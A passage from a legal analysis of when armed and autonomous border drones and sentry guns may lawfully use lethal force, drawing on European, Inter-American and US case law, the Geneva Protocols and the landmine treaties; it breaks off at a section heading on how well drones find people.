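Under the judgment, shooting is in principle not absolutely necessary if officers know that the person they want to arrest threatens nobody's life or safety and do not suspect them of a violent offence. This is true even if the person will get away.

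The usual reasons for shooting at a border generally do not satisfy this rule. Illegal entry may be an offence, but it does not endanger anyone's life. Someone who runs away is normally becoming less of a threat. Ignoring a warning is even weaker evidence of a threat, since the person may not have heard or understood it. In Kakoulli's case, for example, a villager saw him facing the soldiers and heard him ask one of them whether he knew Greek.

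Later Cypriot cases had the same outcome. In *Andreou v. Turkey*, a woman was shot in the abdomen while standing outside the UN buffer zone. The European Court of Human Rights found the force excessive because she was unarmed and had not behaved violently. In another case, a Cypriot guard crossed the ceasefire line to greet his Turkish counterpart. Brehm takes it to show that officers must still assess whether lethal force is necessary, even against someone in an enemy uniform.

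The Inter-American Court of Human Rights applied similar reasoning in *Nadege Dorzema v. Dominican Republic* (2012). Dominican soldiers had chased and fired on a truck carrying Haitian migrants after it failed to stop at a checkpoint. Seven people died. The court found a violation of the right to life because the migrants had posed no threat that justified the shooting. Brehm cites this judgment alongside *Kakoulli* for the rule that officers must sometimes let a person escape.

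The answer is less clear for people whom officers suspect of a violent crime. The rule in *Kakoulli* does not cover them, and Principle 9 allows officers to fire at a fleeing person who presents a grave threat to life. Police might therefore be allowed to shoot a gunman who has just killed several people and is running towards a village with his rifle. They would still need good reason to believe that they had found the right man and that only a shot could protect the villagers. A drone that has only labelled a figure "person" seems unlikely to give them good reason to believe either.

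### Lesser means and warnings

Principle 4 of the United Nations text requires officers to try non-violent means first, as far as possible. Under Principle 2, governments should equip them with less dangerous weapons and with protective gear, such as shields and bullet-proof vehicles, to reduce the need to use any weapon.

An unarmed border drone arguably protects guards as a shield does, by letting them watch a suspicious person from a safe distance and follow them until a patrol is ready. This makes a shot harder to justify. A guard about to lose sight of someone in the dark might otherwise say he had only one chance to act, but with a drone overhead he can probably still find the person twenty minutes later.

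The state also has to give the operator ways to use the time the drone gains. If it installs a machine gun at the post but no loudspeaker, and keeps no patrol nearby, the operator may have to choose between shooting and doing nothing. The law-enforcement test would normally require the operator to do nothing, and the lack of better options would count against the people who designed the post.

Warnings are also harder to give from far away. A loudspeaker warning must be loud enough to hear and in a language the person is likely to understand, and the operator needs some way to observe the response. The court in *Kakoulli* repeated that officers must fire warning shots into the air with the gun almost vertical, so that the shots cannot hit the suspect. This would be difficult for a drone whose gun points downwards.

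### Planning and the people the shooter cannot see

In *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court examined the planning of an operation as well as the decision to fire. British soldiers had shot three members of the Irish Republican Army in Gibraltar in 1988, believing the suspects were about to set off a car bomb by remote control. The three were unarmed and had no detonator with them, and there was no bomb in the car they had parked there.

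In *Case of McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom*, all the judges agreed that the soldiers were not to blame for believing what their superiors had told them. They accepted that the soldiers honestly thought they had to shoot to save lives, so the soldiers' actions did not in themselves violate Article 2. But the court found, by ten votes to nine, that the United Kingdom had violated the article through its control of the operation. The authorities had let the suspects enter Gibraltar when they could have stopped them, and had not allowed enough for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong. They had then given that intelligence to soldiers trained to shoot until a suspect was dead.

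The same division could arise with a drone. If software wrongly identified a person as aiming a rifle at a patrol, a court might accept that the operator honestly believed there was a threat. The state would still have to explain why it relied on that software and what it had done to catch mistakes.

Planning must also account for people the officers cannot see. In *Alkhatib*, the court could not establish whether the coastguards had seen anyone besides the pilot, but it said that not seeing the passengers would not have excused them. Smugglers often used that route to carry passengers from Turkey, so the coastguards should have checked for them before firing. The court also called it extremely dangerous to fire at the engine of a moving boat, and most of the 13 bullets apparently missed. An operator whose drone shows only the roof of a truck has a similar duty to find out who might be inside.

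A year later, the court decided a case about another death at sea. *Asking migrants to document their killing* (Geraki Trimi, 2025) recounts how officers from Frontex, the EU's border agency, and the Greek coastguard intercepted a yacht carrying 94 migrants near the island of Symi. A Frontex officer jumped aboard, and the two skippers attacked him. A Greek officer fired warning shots and then aimed at one skipper's feet. A bullet went through a thin wall into the cabin where the passengers were and killed a boy named Ameer.

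*Affaire Almukhlas et Al-Maliki c. Grèce* (2025) concerned a boy killed in a Greek coastguard shooting. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation because the authorities had not kept the danger to life to a minimum. According to the registry's summary, nothing showed that they had specially prepared the operation or assessed the risk of using firearms. In RSA's *ECHR condemns Greece over deadly coast guard shooting*, a lawyer for the family said the boy died because protecting the people on board was not the coastguard's main goal.

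However, the court did not find that the shot itself was excessive, because the evidence left some facts in doubt. Geraki Trimi objects that this made the parents prove that the shot was unnecessary, although the state normally has to prove that lethal force was necessary. Judge Hüseynov dissented for the same reason. The objection is persuasive, particularly since the state's poor investigation was partly why evidence was missing. In *Alkhatib*, where the investigation was also poor, the court had counted the uncertainty against the government. The two rulings are hard to reconcile on this point, but both require a state to plan for passengers before anyone fires.

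### Why a rule to shoot anyone in a zone fails

East Germany set the closest precedent for an autonomous gun on a peacetime border. After about two and a half million people fled to West Germany between 1949 and 1961, East Germany built the Berlin Wall and lined the rest of its western border with mines and devices that fired automatically. The best known device, the SM-70, hung on the border fence and sprayed metal fragments when someone disturbed a tripwire. West German prosecutors counted 264 deaths at the border from all causes, while another group counted 938.

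The European Court of Human Rights considered East Germany's border system after German courts had convicted three former East German leaders over some of the deaths. Most of the victims in the case were very young, none was armed, and all they wanted was to leave the country. The court condemned both the orders to protect the border at all costs and the mines and automatic devices, which it criticised for their "automatic and indiscriminate effect". It held that the force that killed the victims was in no sense absolutely necessary.

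There are two reasons for caution about this precedent. The leaders had complained that their convictions punished them under rules made after the event, so the court mainly had to decide whether their acts were already crimes at the time, and it found that they were. The court also gave weight to how rarely ordinary East Germans could leave legally. A state that guards its border against people coming in could argue that it is not imprisoning its own population, but this distinction does not help it much, because the court still found a violation when Kakoulli was shot after entering forbidden territory.

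The court was less absolute in *Paşa and Erkan Erol v. Turkey* (2006). Turkish security forces had laid mines around their station, and a boy, Erkan Erol, lost a leg when he followed his sheep into the minefield. According to Brehm, the court accepted that the mines were there to protect the security forces and that nobody had meant to harm the boy. The forces had put up a fence and signs and warned the villagers. But the minefield was on the village's grazing land, and the court found these precautions clearly insufficient. It held that Turkey had violated the boy's right to life, even though he survived.

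Brehm concludes that human rights law does not rule out every automated killing zone but makes one very hard to operate lawfully. Enough pressure on the ground triggers a mine, and any warm, human-shaped object might trigger a simple sentry gun. The sensor pattern that triggers a weapon is its target profile. If the profile fits everyone who might enter the zone, the state must keep out everyone it has no right to kill. Brehm notes that defectors and, on one occasion, a South Korean civilian have crossed the Korean DMZ, which supporters of sentry guns often describe as a place without civilians. She also criticises the Erol judgment for citing a treaty that did not exist at the time of the accident, which makes the judgment a weaker authority.

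A zone may also be poorly marked or cover land that people need. B'Tselem, an Israeli human rights organisation, alleged in 2006 that Israel had turned parts of the Gaza perimeter into areas where soldiers could fire at anyone who entered. Brehm reports that the boundaries on the Gaza side were neither clearly marked nor fenced. By one 2011 estimate, about 35% of Gaza's farmland lay in the areas dangerous to enter. Where law-enforcement rules apply, this makes the policy harder to defend as proportionate, because people who stay away lose the use of land they need.

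Brehm argues that even if a gun could reliably distinguish smugglers from farmers, that would not be enough to justify firing, because everyone has a right to life, not just the innocent. Police may not shoot a convicted murderer simply because he is a murderer. They need a reason based on what he is doing at that moment. A rule such as "fire at anyone who passes the fence after two warnings" cannot provide that reason, because it is written before anyone arrives.

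Brehm draws on Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti's argument that a state must consider how its force affects the individual in the circumstances of the moment. An autonomous weapon commits the state in advance. Brehm makes a similar point about prisoner-of-war camps, where guarding is law enforcement even during a war. According to a standard commentary on the Geneva Conventions, guards may not open fire automatically even if a prisoner crosses an established "death line".

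One objection is that police rules are also written in advance. Engineers could in theory program a gun to fire only at a person who is aiming a weapon at someone else. This would be much better than a zone rule because it depends on a threat, not just on location. But an officer applying a general rule can notice facts its author did not foresee. The "gunman" may be a hunter, a child with a toy or a border guard from the neighbouring state. Brehm therefore wants a person to be actively involved in every use of force outside hostilities.

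She leaves one possible exception open. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, imagined a hostage-taker who comes into view for a fraction of a second. Police might use a system that recognises his face and fires faster than any sniper could. People have already decided that the man is threatening lives, and they supervise the system throughout, so it chooses only when to fire. A gun that watches a footpath all night is very different, because nobody has made that decision about the people it might shoot.

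### A drone has no life to defend

Police usually justify a shooting by saying that the officer was in danger. Brehm points out that this justification no longer applies if a machine keeps the officer out of danger. People who throw stones at a border drone may be committing an offence, but neither the offence nor the loss of the drone threatens anyone's life, so the state may not kill them to protect it.

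In *Alkhatib*, the smugglers' boat had torn the patrol boat's air tube, leaving a hole about one centimetre long. The court asked whether the collisions had put the two crew members in real and immediate danger, and found that this had not been proved. It did not treat the damage by itself as a justification. If the patrol boat had been uncrewed, defending its crew could not have been a justification either.

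The state may still use lethal force to defend other people. Someone who shoots at a drone with a rifle is armed and willing to fire, and may be about to shoot at a nearby patrol. The patrol might also depend on the drone to warn it of an ambush. In either case, the justification would be the danger to the patrol. An operator who cannot identify a person in danger has no such justification.

Heyns objected to arming police drones partly because distance can make force too easy to use. An officer behind a screen may know less about the scene and feel less connected to the person there. His objection to autonomous weapons, as Brehm reports it, goes further: algorithms determine in advance, from hypothetical cases, when force will be used, before any emergency makes that decision unavoidable.

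The best argument for arming police drones is that a remote officer can wait before firing. An officer who meets an armed suspect at close range may have a second to decide and good reason to be frightened. A drone's operator is in no danger from the suspect and can give another warning, look from a different angle or call a colleague who speaks the right language. Nobody dies if the suspect shoots at the drone first, so on this view a police force with armed drones might kill fewer people.

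This is a good argument for keeping officers out of danger, but a weaker one for arming the drone, because an unarmed drone provides the same extra time. Arming it helps only when another person is in immediate danger and no officer on the ground can help quickly enough, which is probably rare on most borders. The argument also assumes that officers will use the extra time to be careful. The law can hold remote officers to a stricter standard, since they have less excuse for a hasty shot. The argument doesn't answer Heyns's objection to autonomous weapons, because a weapon that fires without human approval gives up the advantage of waiting.

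### American and European border rules

In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not let police kill a suspect merely to prevent an escape. A Memphis officer had shot Edward Garner, a 15-year-old burglary suspect, as he climbed a fence to get away, though the officer was reasonably sure the boy was unarmed. Tennessee law allowed officers to use all necessary means to make an arrest. Under the ruling, officers may use deadly force against a fleeing suspect only if they have probable cause to believe that the suspect poses a significant threat of death or serious injury to them or others, and they must give a warning where feasible.

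*Garner*, like *Kakoulli*, would forbid shooting an unarmed migrant who runs. But it gives officers more freedom with dangerous suspects, because a significant threat need not be imminent. An officer may be able to shoot a fleeing man if there is probable cause to believe that he has seriously injured someone, even if he is not about to hurt anyone else. Principle 9 would also require an intentional killing to be strictly unavoidable to protect life.

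US Customs and Border Protection's 2021 use-of-force policy is closer to the UN standard. It allows agents to use deadly force only if they reasonably believe that the person poses an imminent danger of death or serious physical injury to an agent or someone else. But an agency policy is much easier to change than the Supreme Court's interpretation of the Constitution. American courts also judge force from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene, which is hard to apply to an operator watching from many miles away.

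Under a 2019 EU regulation, Frontex officers may carry and use weapons only with the host country's consent, and must normally act in the presence of its border guards and under its national law. Force must be necessary and proportionate, and firearms are a last resort against serious danger. The regulation was written for officers carrying service weapons, so an armed drone would raise questions it does not address. For example, the requirement to work alongside local guards would mean little if the person firing were in a control room in another country.

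### The three people near the police post

In the peacetime version of the encounter, the operator may not fire, because none of the three people is attacking or threatening anyone. Even if all three are entering illegally, the police may only stop and arrest them. Officers can call out through a loudspeaker, turn on a light and send a patrol while the drone keeps the group in view.

The answer would be the same if the three ran away or ignored the loudspeaker, or if one of them threw a stone at the drone and broke it.

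If the long object one of them is carrying were a rifle, the situation would be more dangerous, but that alone would not justify a shot. The European Court of Human Rights mentioned a rifle as a visible weapon that could threaten soldiers from a distance, so the police would have good reason to take cover and keep the patrol back. But a man with a rifle on his shoulder may be a hunter, and he is not yet about to shoot anyone.

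The answer could change if he aimed the rifle at the post. The drone has no life to defend, but the people inside the post would be within range of an ordinary rifle at 300 metres. If they were safe behind a thick wall, they could probably wait. If a patrol were standing in the open, or he had already started shooting at it, or he turned the rifle on one of his companions, the operator might have no other way to save a life. The operator would have to give a warning unless the delay would get someone killed.

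Even then, only the man with the rifle could be a lawful target. His two companions would still be protected, and a burst of machine-gun fire might easily hit them. If he dropped the rifle or fell wounded, the operator would have to stop firing. The police would then have to get medical help to him as soon as possible. The drone and the gun cannot do this, so a post that is prepared to shoot people needs someone nearby who can treat them. In one of the East German cases, guards shot a 20-year-old man in the back as he climbed the Berlin Wall, and he bled to death because he did not reach a hospital for two hours.

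## When a border drone may kill in an armed conflict

In an armed conflict, a soldier may shoot an enemy soldier who is asleep, eating or walking away, because the conduct-of-hostilities rules do not require an imminent threat. The attacker still has to establish who the person is, whether they have surrendered or are too wounded or sick to fight, and who else the attack might harm.

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out most of these checks. Both Koreas have joined it. The United States and Israel have not, though they accept many of its rules as customary law. No separate treaty covers autonomous weapons, as Anews reported in November 2026 after a review conference in Geneva, so the same rules apply however a gun at a border post is fired.

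### Why an enemy soldier is a target without being a threat

Members of a state's armed forces, apart from medical and religious staff, are combatants. They have a right to fight, so an enemy who captures them may not try them just for having fought. In return, the enemy may attack them at almost any time. The usual justification is that a war aims to weaken the other side's forces, and a sleeping soldier can fight the next day. If a rule made armies wait until each enemy soldier was about to shoot, they could not ambush a column or shell a barracks, and they would probably ignore the rule.

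Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, write that the law of armed conflict was never meant to ensure a "fair fight". A drone has no life to defend, which rules out many shots in peacetime but makes no difference in war, because the soldier firing does not need to be in danger.

The rules are harder to apply to armed groups because their members have no combatant status and often no uniform. The ICRC treats people much like soldiers if their continuing role is to fight for the group, and treats everyone else around them as civilians.

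### Distinction and the benefit of the doubt

An operator who relies on a person's status to justify an attack needs good reason to believe that the person has that status. Under Article 50 of the Protocol, broadly, anyone outside the armed forces is a civilian, and an attacker who is in doubt about a person's status must treat that person as a civilian.

States disagree about how much doubt triggers the presumption that a person is a civilian. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that the presumption applies only where substantial doubt remains, and that it does not override a commander's duty to protect his own troops. The US Defense Department used to deny that customary law contained any such presumption. In 2023 it revised its manual to tell commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. In *Galić* (2003), a case about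 sniping and shelling in Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether the attacker could reasonably believe, on the information available, that the target was a combatant. It mentioned clothing, activity, age and sex as relevant facts. A thermal camera at 300 metres can show activity but reveals little about the other three.

Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, suggests that a machine might identify enemy troops by looking for every human-sized heat source within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. This target profile might work on a battlefield where only soldiers carry guns, but on a mountain border it would also fit hunters and farmers guarding their animals.

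Attackers must also do "everything feasible" to verify their targets, as *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note from the British non-profit Article 36, describes. Lawyers disagree about whether a person has to do this checking or software could. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari, 2026) examines what the duty requires once a machine selects the target. Either way, a drone makes more checking feasible. A sentry with binoculars may have one poor view of a figure in the dark, but a drone's operator can often fly lower or follow the figure until it reaches a trench or a farmhouse. The operator therefore has less excuse for guessing, unless waiting would endanger other soldiers.

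### Civilians who join the fighting

Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance, an act counts as direct participation only if it is likely to harm a party's military operations, or to kill or injure people or destroy property. It must also cause that harm fairly directly and be meant to help one side against the other. Acting as a lookout for an ambush meets this test, but selling food to soldiers does not.

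The operator therefore needs to know what the person is doing and for whom. A villager carrying a rifle to keep looters away is not taking part in the fighting, but an unarmed villager radioing the post's position to enemy mortars probably is. Software that detects weapons could misjudge both. Even a small child may act as a scout, and Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, has described such an incident in Afghanistan.

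Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they are taking part in the fighting, which the ICRC says includes travelling to an attack and returning from it. A civilian who fired a mortar last week and is now fetching water has regained protection, so a match with an old photograph is not enough to justify a strike. American officials and some military lawyers object that this lets people farm by day and fight by night. The ICRC answers that people who repeatedly fight for an armed group have a continuing combat role, so they do not regain protection between attacks.

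### People out of the fight

Article 41 of the Protocol forbids attacks on anyone hors de combat. A person is hors de combat if they have been captured by the enemy, clearly express an intention to surrender, or cannot defend themselves because of wounds or sickness. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. The ban applies even if the attacker did not recognise that a person was hors de combat but should have.

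An operator has to keep checking the target after the first burst of fire. A soldier who falls may be dying or may be taking cover to shoot back, and a thermal image shows a warm shape on the ground in either case. The law does not require soldiers to stop firing every time someone falls. But if a man has been lying in the open for several minutes, away from his weapon, the operator should ask whether he can still fight. An automatic gun whose target profile is "warm and human-shaped" could keep firing at him because he still matches that profile.

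### Civilian losses and the duty to call off an attack

The attacker must not fire on a lawful target if the expected harm to nearby civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The Protocol gives no ratio between the two. Attacking two soldiers who are carrying an anti-tank missile towards the post offers a greater military advantage than attacking two soldiers who are going home on leave, so the same risk to a villager walking beside them could be acceptable in the first case and excessive in the second.

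The operator needs to know who is near the target and where the rounds will land, including those that miss. The operator also needs some idea of what the attack will achieve. A commander has to supply this, because neither the drone nor its software can work it out from the images.

Article 57 also requires attackers to choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, and to give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that civilian losses would be excessive. The operator therefore needs live video, a working link to the gun and enough time to stop an attack. If the video arrives five seconds late, a child could walk into the line of fire before the operator sees her.

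Commanders must take constant care to spare civilians, and it is hard to see how they can do that by removing the only person who could notice a mistake. A lawyer could argue that an unattended gun never triggers the duty to cancel an attack, because nothing "becomes apparent" when nobody is watching, but commanders would then benefit from not watching.

### When an attack begins

The Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence. The time of an attack is clear when an operator fires a gun, but harder to determine when the gun is autonomous. An officer might switch it on at dusk, and it might fire at three in the morning at someone who was at home when the officer made that decision. The cause, according to ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), is that sensor readings and a general target profile trigger the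 strike, so the user does not choose each target beforehand.

If the attack begins when the officer activates the drone at dusk, the officer must carry out every check then, for everyone who might match the profile before morning. Sparrow finds it natural to think of launching a weapon as launching an attack on everything it might hit. The wider the profile and the longer the weapon runs, the more likely it is that someone who matches the profile has surrendered.

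If each detection begins a new attack, the checks start again whenever the drone detects a person. This protects people better, but only if the checks are done. With no human involved, the software would have to do them.

Whether a night's shooting looks lawful could depend on whether it counts as one attack or several. Suppose ten groups use a path in one night, and nine are enemy patrols and one is a family. An officer who treats the whole night as a single attack might argue that the expected death of the family is not excessive compared with the military advantage of defeating nine patrols. If the family's arrival starts a separate attack, there is no military advantage to weigh against their deaths.

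Lawyers have already had this argument about mines. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol records a general feeling among experts that an attack takes place whenever a mine directly endangers a person. By the same reasoning, a sentry gun's attack would start when somebody walks into range while the gun is live, before any shot and possibly hours after activation. That seems the best of the three answers for a footpath, because the checks then take place when there is a particular person to check.

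Commanders can make the disagreement matter less by running the weapon only briefly and over a small area. If a gun is live for two minutes against a trench that an officer is watching, activation and detection happen at almost the same time. Brehm wants people to actively and constantly control every attack, and to limit each one in space and time so that they can notice changes. The ICRC recommends limits on duration, area and scale, and would confine autonomous weapons to places without civilians. It would also ban those designed or used to attack people directly, which would rule out an autonomous gun on a footpath.

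### The argument that an empty zone contains only enemies

Supporters of autonomous sentry guns in Korea argue that nobody has an innocent reason to be in the DMZ.

The argument has force even if civilians keep their rights when they cross a line, because a person's presence in a closed zone is evidence of who they are. Someone in the middle of the DMZ has passed fences, minefields and warning signs, and may have ignored a loudspeaker too. The danger is also real, since 31 North Korean commandos crossed the zone in January 1968 and got close to the presidential residence in Seoul. A sentry who waited to see a uniform might be killed first. The law requires a reasonable belief, not certainty, and a commander in a shooting war could reasonably believe that people advancing through such a place are enemy soldiers.

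But about 140 people live in the DMZ, in Daeseong-dong, a farming village in its southern half. Others enter without meaning any harm. In July 2025, South Korean troops detected an unarmed North Korean civilian near the demarcation line and spent about 20 hours tracking him and guiding him to safety. In June 2024, groups of North Korean soldiers, many carrying pickaxes and other tools, crossed the line several times and went back after warning broadcasts and warning shots. The South Korean military thought they had probably crossed by accident, since undergrowth covered the markers.

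The presumption can be wrong about who someone is, as the case of the civilian in 2025 shows, but even when it is right, the operator may not know that a soldier wants to defect. In October 2012, a North Korean soldier got through the fences on the east coast and knocked on the door of a South Korean barracks to give himself up. A gun set to treat him as an enemy soldier would have classified him correctly and killed him even though he was trying to surrender.

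A defector also has to avoid being shot by his own side, so he will probably move at night, keep low and stay away from the obvious paths, as an infiltrator would. If he has given no sign of surrender, international humanitarian law does not yet protect him, and in open war the gun might lawfully kill him. This is a reason to give him a chance to surrender, for example by using a loudspeaker to tell him to stop and raise his hands.

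US forces tried the empty-zone idea in Vietnam, where they declared "free-fire zones" after telling civilians to leave. Many civilians stayed because their homes and fields were there. Civilians do not become combatants by staying after a warning to leave.

Presence in a closed zone can be evidence that someone is a lawful target, and during heavy fighting it may be strong evidence. But a target profile cannot rest on presence alone, because the commander would then be resolving every doubt against people before seeing them. The evidence is much weaker in a long ceasefire, when most people who enter are defectors, work parties or people who have strayed in.

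### Surrendering to a machine

Sparrow, a philosopher, thinks autonomous weapons would have difficulty recognising surrender even if they could tell soldiers from civilians. A machine would have to detect that a man has left cover, dropped his weapon and put up his hands, which Sparrow thought in 2015 was beyond most computer vision. The makers of the SGR-A1 already claimed at the time that it could detect raised arms, and software has since become much better at recognising posture.

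His other point, that recognising surrender means recognising an intention, has held up better, because signals of surrender vary between armies and situations. Some soldiers pretend to surrender and then open fire, which is a war crime called perfidy. A machine that always held fire when it detected raised hands would be easy to trick, but one that gave that signal less weight after a trick might kill the next people who surrendered honestly.

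Sparrow considers several ways to keep autonomous weapons from attacking people who are surrendering. Armies could issue electronic "surrender beacons", but militias would not have them, and a soldier who lost his could no longer surrender. Machines could attack only people who are firing, but troops would soon learn to stop firing when one came near. A human could approve each attack, but Sparrow objects that this sacrifices two of the main advantages of autonomy, speed and the ability to fight without a radio link. The objection is weaker at a fixed border post, where the army can connect the gun by cable instead of radio.

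One reply to Sparrow is that human soldiers make mistakes too. The roboticist Ronald Arkin would accept a machine that does as well as soldiers do in the field, and Trabucco, in *Beyond the Ban*, makes a similar comparison for IHL as a whole. Sparrow answers that we already expect soldiers to do better than their average record. We expect them to make every reasonable effort to see whether someone has surrendered, and it would be strange to expect less when the army sends a robot.

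In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood (2025) responds to the objection that autonomous weapons cannot pick up subtle cues. He argues that the principle of distinction limits where and when commanders may use these weapons but does not justify a blanket ban. Sparrow would largely agree about submarines and aircraft, where the question of surrender rarely arises or the signals are simple. He thinks the problem is worst with infantry and irregular fighters in cities or jungle. A drone would have almost as much difficulty reading the cues of people on a wooded border path at night.

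Many ordinary weapons cannot recognise surrender. A heavy torpedo may run for up to 40 minutes, and if the enemy ship surrenders in that time, Sparrow calls its sinking a tragedy but not a war crime. He says such a weapon is on a "tight leash" because the person who launched it has just checked the target. A machine that hunts for weeks over a wide area is on a "long leash", and nobody has checked any particular target. Sparrow admits that he remains conflicted about these cases. An autonomous gun that watches a path all night is much closer to a long leash than a tight one, even though it never moves.

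Article 40 of the Protocol forbids ordering that there shall be no survivors, or fighting on that basis. ICRC (2026) warned in August that autonomous weapons could endanger wounded and surrendering combatants and might violate this ban on denying quarter. Whether they do depends on whether the ban covers only a deliberate policy of killing everyone or requires armies to preserve a real opportunity to surrender, which Sparrow leaves open. Under the first reading, a commander who uses an autonomous weapon but wishes it were better at recognising surrender has not broken the ban; under the second, he probably has.

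Article 41 protects a person who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, even if the attacker cannot capture him. Some lawyers still doubt that anyone can surrender to a machine that cannot take prisoners. In 1991, Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island surrendered to an unarmed American drone while its operators watched on a screen. A US military log from Iraq in 2007, which WikiLeaks published in 2010, records a helicopter crew asking about two men who were trying to surrender. A lawyer wrongly told the crew that people could not surrender to an aircraft, and the crew killed both men.

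### Fighters on an escape route

*Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) sets out invented cases for states to discuss. It was written for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), which used it in workshops for delegates at the Geneva talks that began on August 31, 2026 (UNODA, 2026). In one case, LAND-155, the state of Alpha is fighting an armed group that hides fighters and weapons in the highlands near the border with Beta. Soldiers will clear the hideout on foot, and one option is to have an autonomous system watch the escape routes and attack fighters withdrawing towards the border.

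The compendium gives questions but no legal conclusions. One question is whether the system could lawfully identify fighters from a group's size and electronic signals. Those alone would probably not be enough under the rules above. In one version of the case, civilians also live or travel near the hideout, and five shepherds carrying phones might look much like a group of fighters to the system.

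If the people on the path are fighters, running away does not protect them from attack, because they have not surrendered and can fight again. The system would need to detect whether one of them stopped and surrendered.

The case also includes bad weather, poor communications and uncertainty about where the border is. Beta has said it will not tolerate military operations on its territory, so a system that follows fighters a hundred metres too far could start a second conflict. Persi Paoli and colleagues ask whether the system would detect that its performance had degraded, and what it would then do. If Alpha cannot answer these questions, it should put soldiers on the escape routes or let some of the fighters go.

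### What the landmine treaties cover

Armies have long used landmines, which kill without a human decision. The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel mines, including their production and stockpiling. It covers munitions placed on or near the ground "or other surface area" and set off by a person's presence, proximity or contact.

The Convention does not ban explosive charges that a soldier sets off by command. One example is the Claymore, a directional mine that fires steel balls. An army bound by the treaty may have a soldier fire it with a switch, but may not rig it to a tripwire, which would set it off without a soldier's decision. No treaty yet makes this distinction for guns.

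An armed drone in flight is not a mine, because nobody has placed it on a surface. A sentry gun on a tower has arguably been placed on one, but it shoots bullets and does not itself explode. An explosive drone that lands beside a path and waits is much closer to a mine. Both sides in Ukraine have used drones this way, normally with a pilot watching through the camera. If software detonated the drone when it sensed a person, the drone would seem to fit the Ottawa definition. A manufacturer might say that it was designed as an aircraft, but it would still endanger people walking past. Brehm notes that the US military's manual would regulate an autonomous weapon as a mine if it met the definition of one.

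A separate treaty, Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, restricts mines without banning them. Armies may use long-lasting anti-personnel mines only in a marked area that soldiers monitor, with fences or other means to keep civilians out. Outside such areas, anti-personnel mines must destroy or deactivate themselves. An army that wants to rely on a zone being empty of civilians therefore has to clear them from it and keep them out.

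Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Ottawa Convention in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia or its ally Belarus and said that the threat to them had grown. They may now make, store and lay anti-personnel mines, but they remain bound by Amended Protocol II, the general rules on distinction and precautions, and the European Convention on Human Rights. If a minefield kills a migrant in peacetime, they could face a case at the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled for the injured shepherd boy in Turkey.

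The withdrawals did not change the law on armed drones, which the Ottawa Convention had mostly never covered, but they gave these countries another option for unattended weapons against infantry. While the Convention bound them, their armies could not use mines and so had a reason to consider sentry guns. Now they can choose between the two. Sentry guns have some advantages over mines: soldiers can switch them off, they can give a warning, and they will not kill civilians decades after the war.

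Much of this advantage depends on someone being there to use the switch. A mine explodes only once, but an unattended gun can fire hundreds of rounds, and an armed drone can also follow people trying to get away.

### The three people at the front line and the ceasefire line

In the front-line version of the encounter, the operator may not fire based on the current image, because the three people in it could equally be enemy soldiers or villagers. He must treat them as civilians while he tries to find out more. He can send the drone lower to look for helmets or packs, or check whether they came from the enemy trenches.

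If he then has good reason to believe that all three are enemy soldiers, he may shoot without warning them or waiting for them to raise a weapon. He may do so even though they are walking away and the long object was a shovel.

Suppose instead that two of the three people are soldiers and the third is a villager showing them the path. She may be taking a direct part in hostilities if she is guiding them to attack the post, but not if they have forced her to show them the way home. If the operator cannot tell which, he has to count her as a civilian when he weighs the attack. A machine gun at 300 metres cannot reliably hit two people and miss the one between them. He might have to wait until she leaves, unless the soldiers are about to do something serious enough to justify the risk to her life.

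If one soldier throws down his rifle and raises his hands, the operator must not aim at him. His companions remain targets until they also surrender or are too badly wounded to fight.

In the ceasefire version, law-enforcement rules should apply, so the operator may shoot only in response to an imminent threat. Even if the rules on hostilities applied, he could not presume that the three were enemy soldiers, because people who cross a quiet line are quite likely to be defectors or lost.

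The armistice is a further obstacle to firing. The Korean armistice, for example, forbids hostile acts within the DMZ, but a patrol that strays across does not necessarily end it. Under the 1907 Hague Regulations, one side may denounce an armistice only if the other seriously violates it, and may resume fighting at once only in urgent cases. A government or senior commander must make that decision. The operator should broadcast the usual warning and keep watching the three people with the drone to see whether they stop, turn back or put up their hands.

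## Knowing who the drone is looking at

Under the peacetime rules, the operator must know that someone is about to kill or seriously injure another person. In war, it may be enough to know that the people on the screen are enemy soldiers who have not surrendered, been captured or been incapacitated. A border drone can give the operator only part of this information.

### Four judgements about the same figure

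Someone watching a drone's video may have to judge whether a person is there and whether that person is armed, hostile or about to attack.

A camera and a classifier (software that sorts what the camera records into categories) can find a person with little human help, because people have a recognisable shape, temperature and way of moving. A classifier can sometimes find a weapon too, if the camera is close enough and nothing covers the weapon.

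A drone's sensors can detect a person's shape and temperature, but whether that person is hostile depends on which side they are on and what they have been doing. The operator therefore needs other evidence, such as a uniform, an intelligence report or knowledge of who uses the path. An imminent attack may have visible signs, but their meaning depends on the context. A man aiming a rifle might be aiming at a patrol or at a deer, so a system that detects weapons well may still be poor at identifying attackers.

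Much of the published research deals only with finding people. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of detectors on military footage from France and Norway. They used only two categories, "person" and "vehicle", and put battle tanks in the same category as family cars. The test therefore did not measure whether a detector could distinguish soldiers from civilians.

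### How well drones find people

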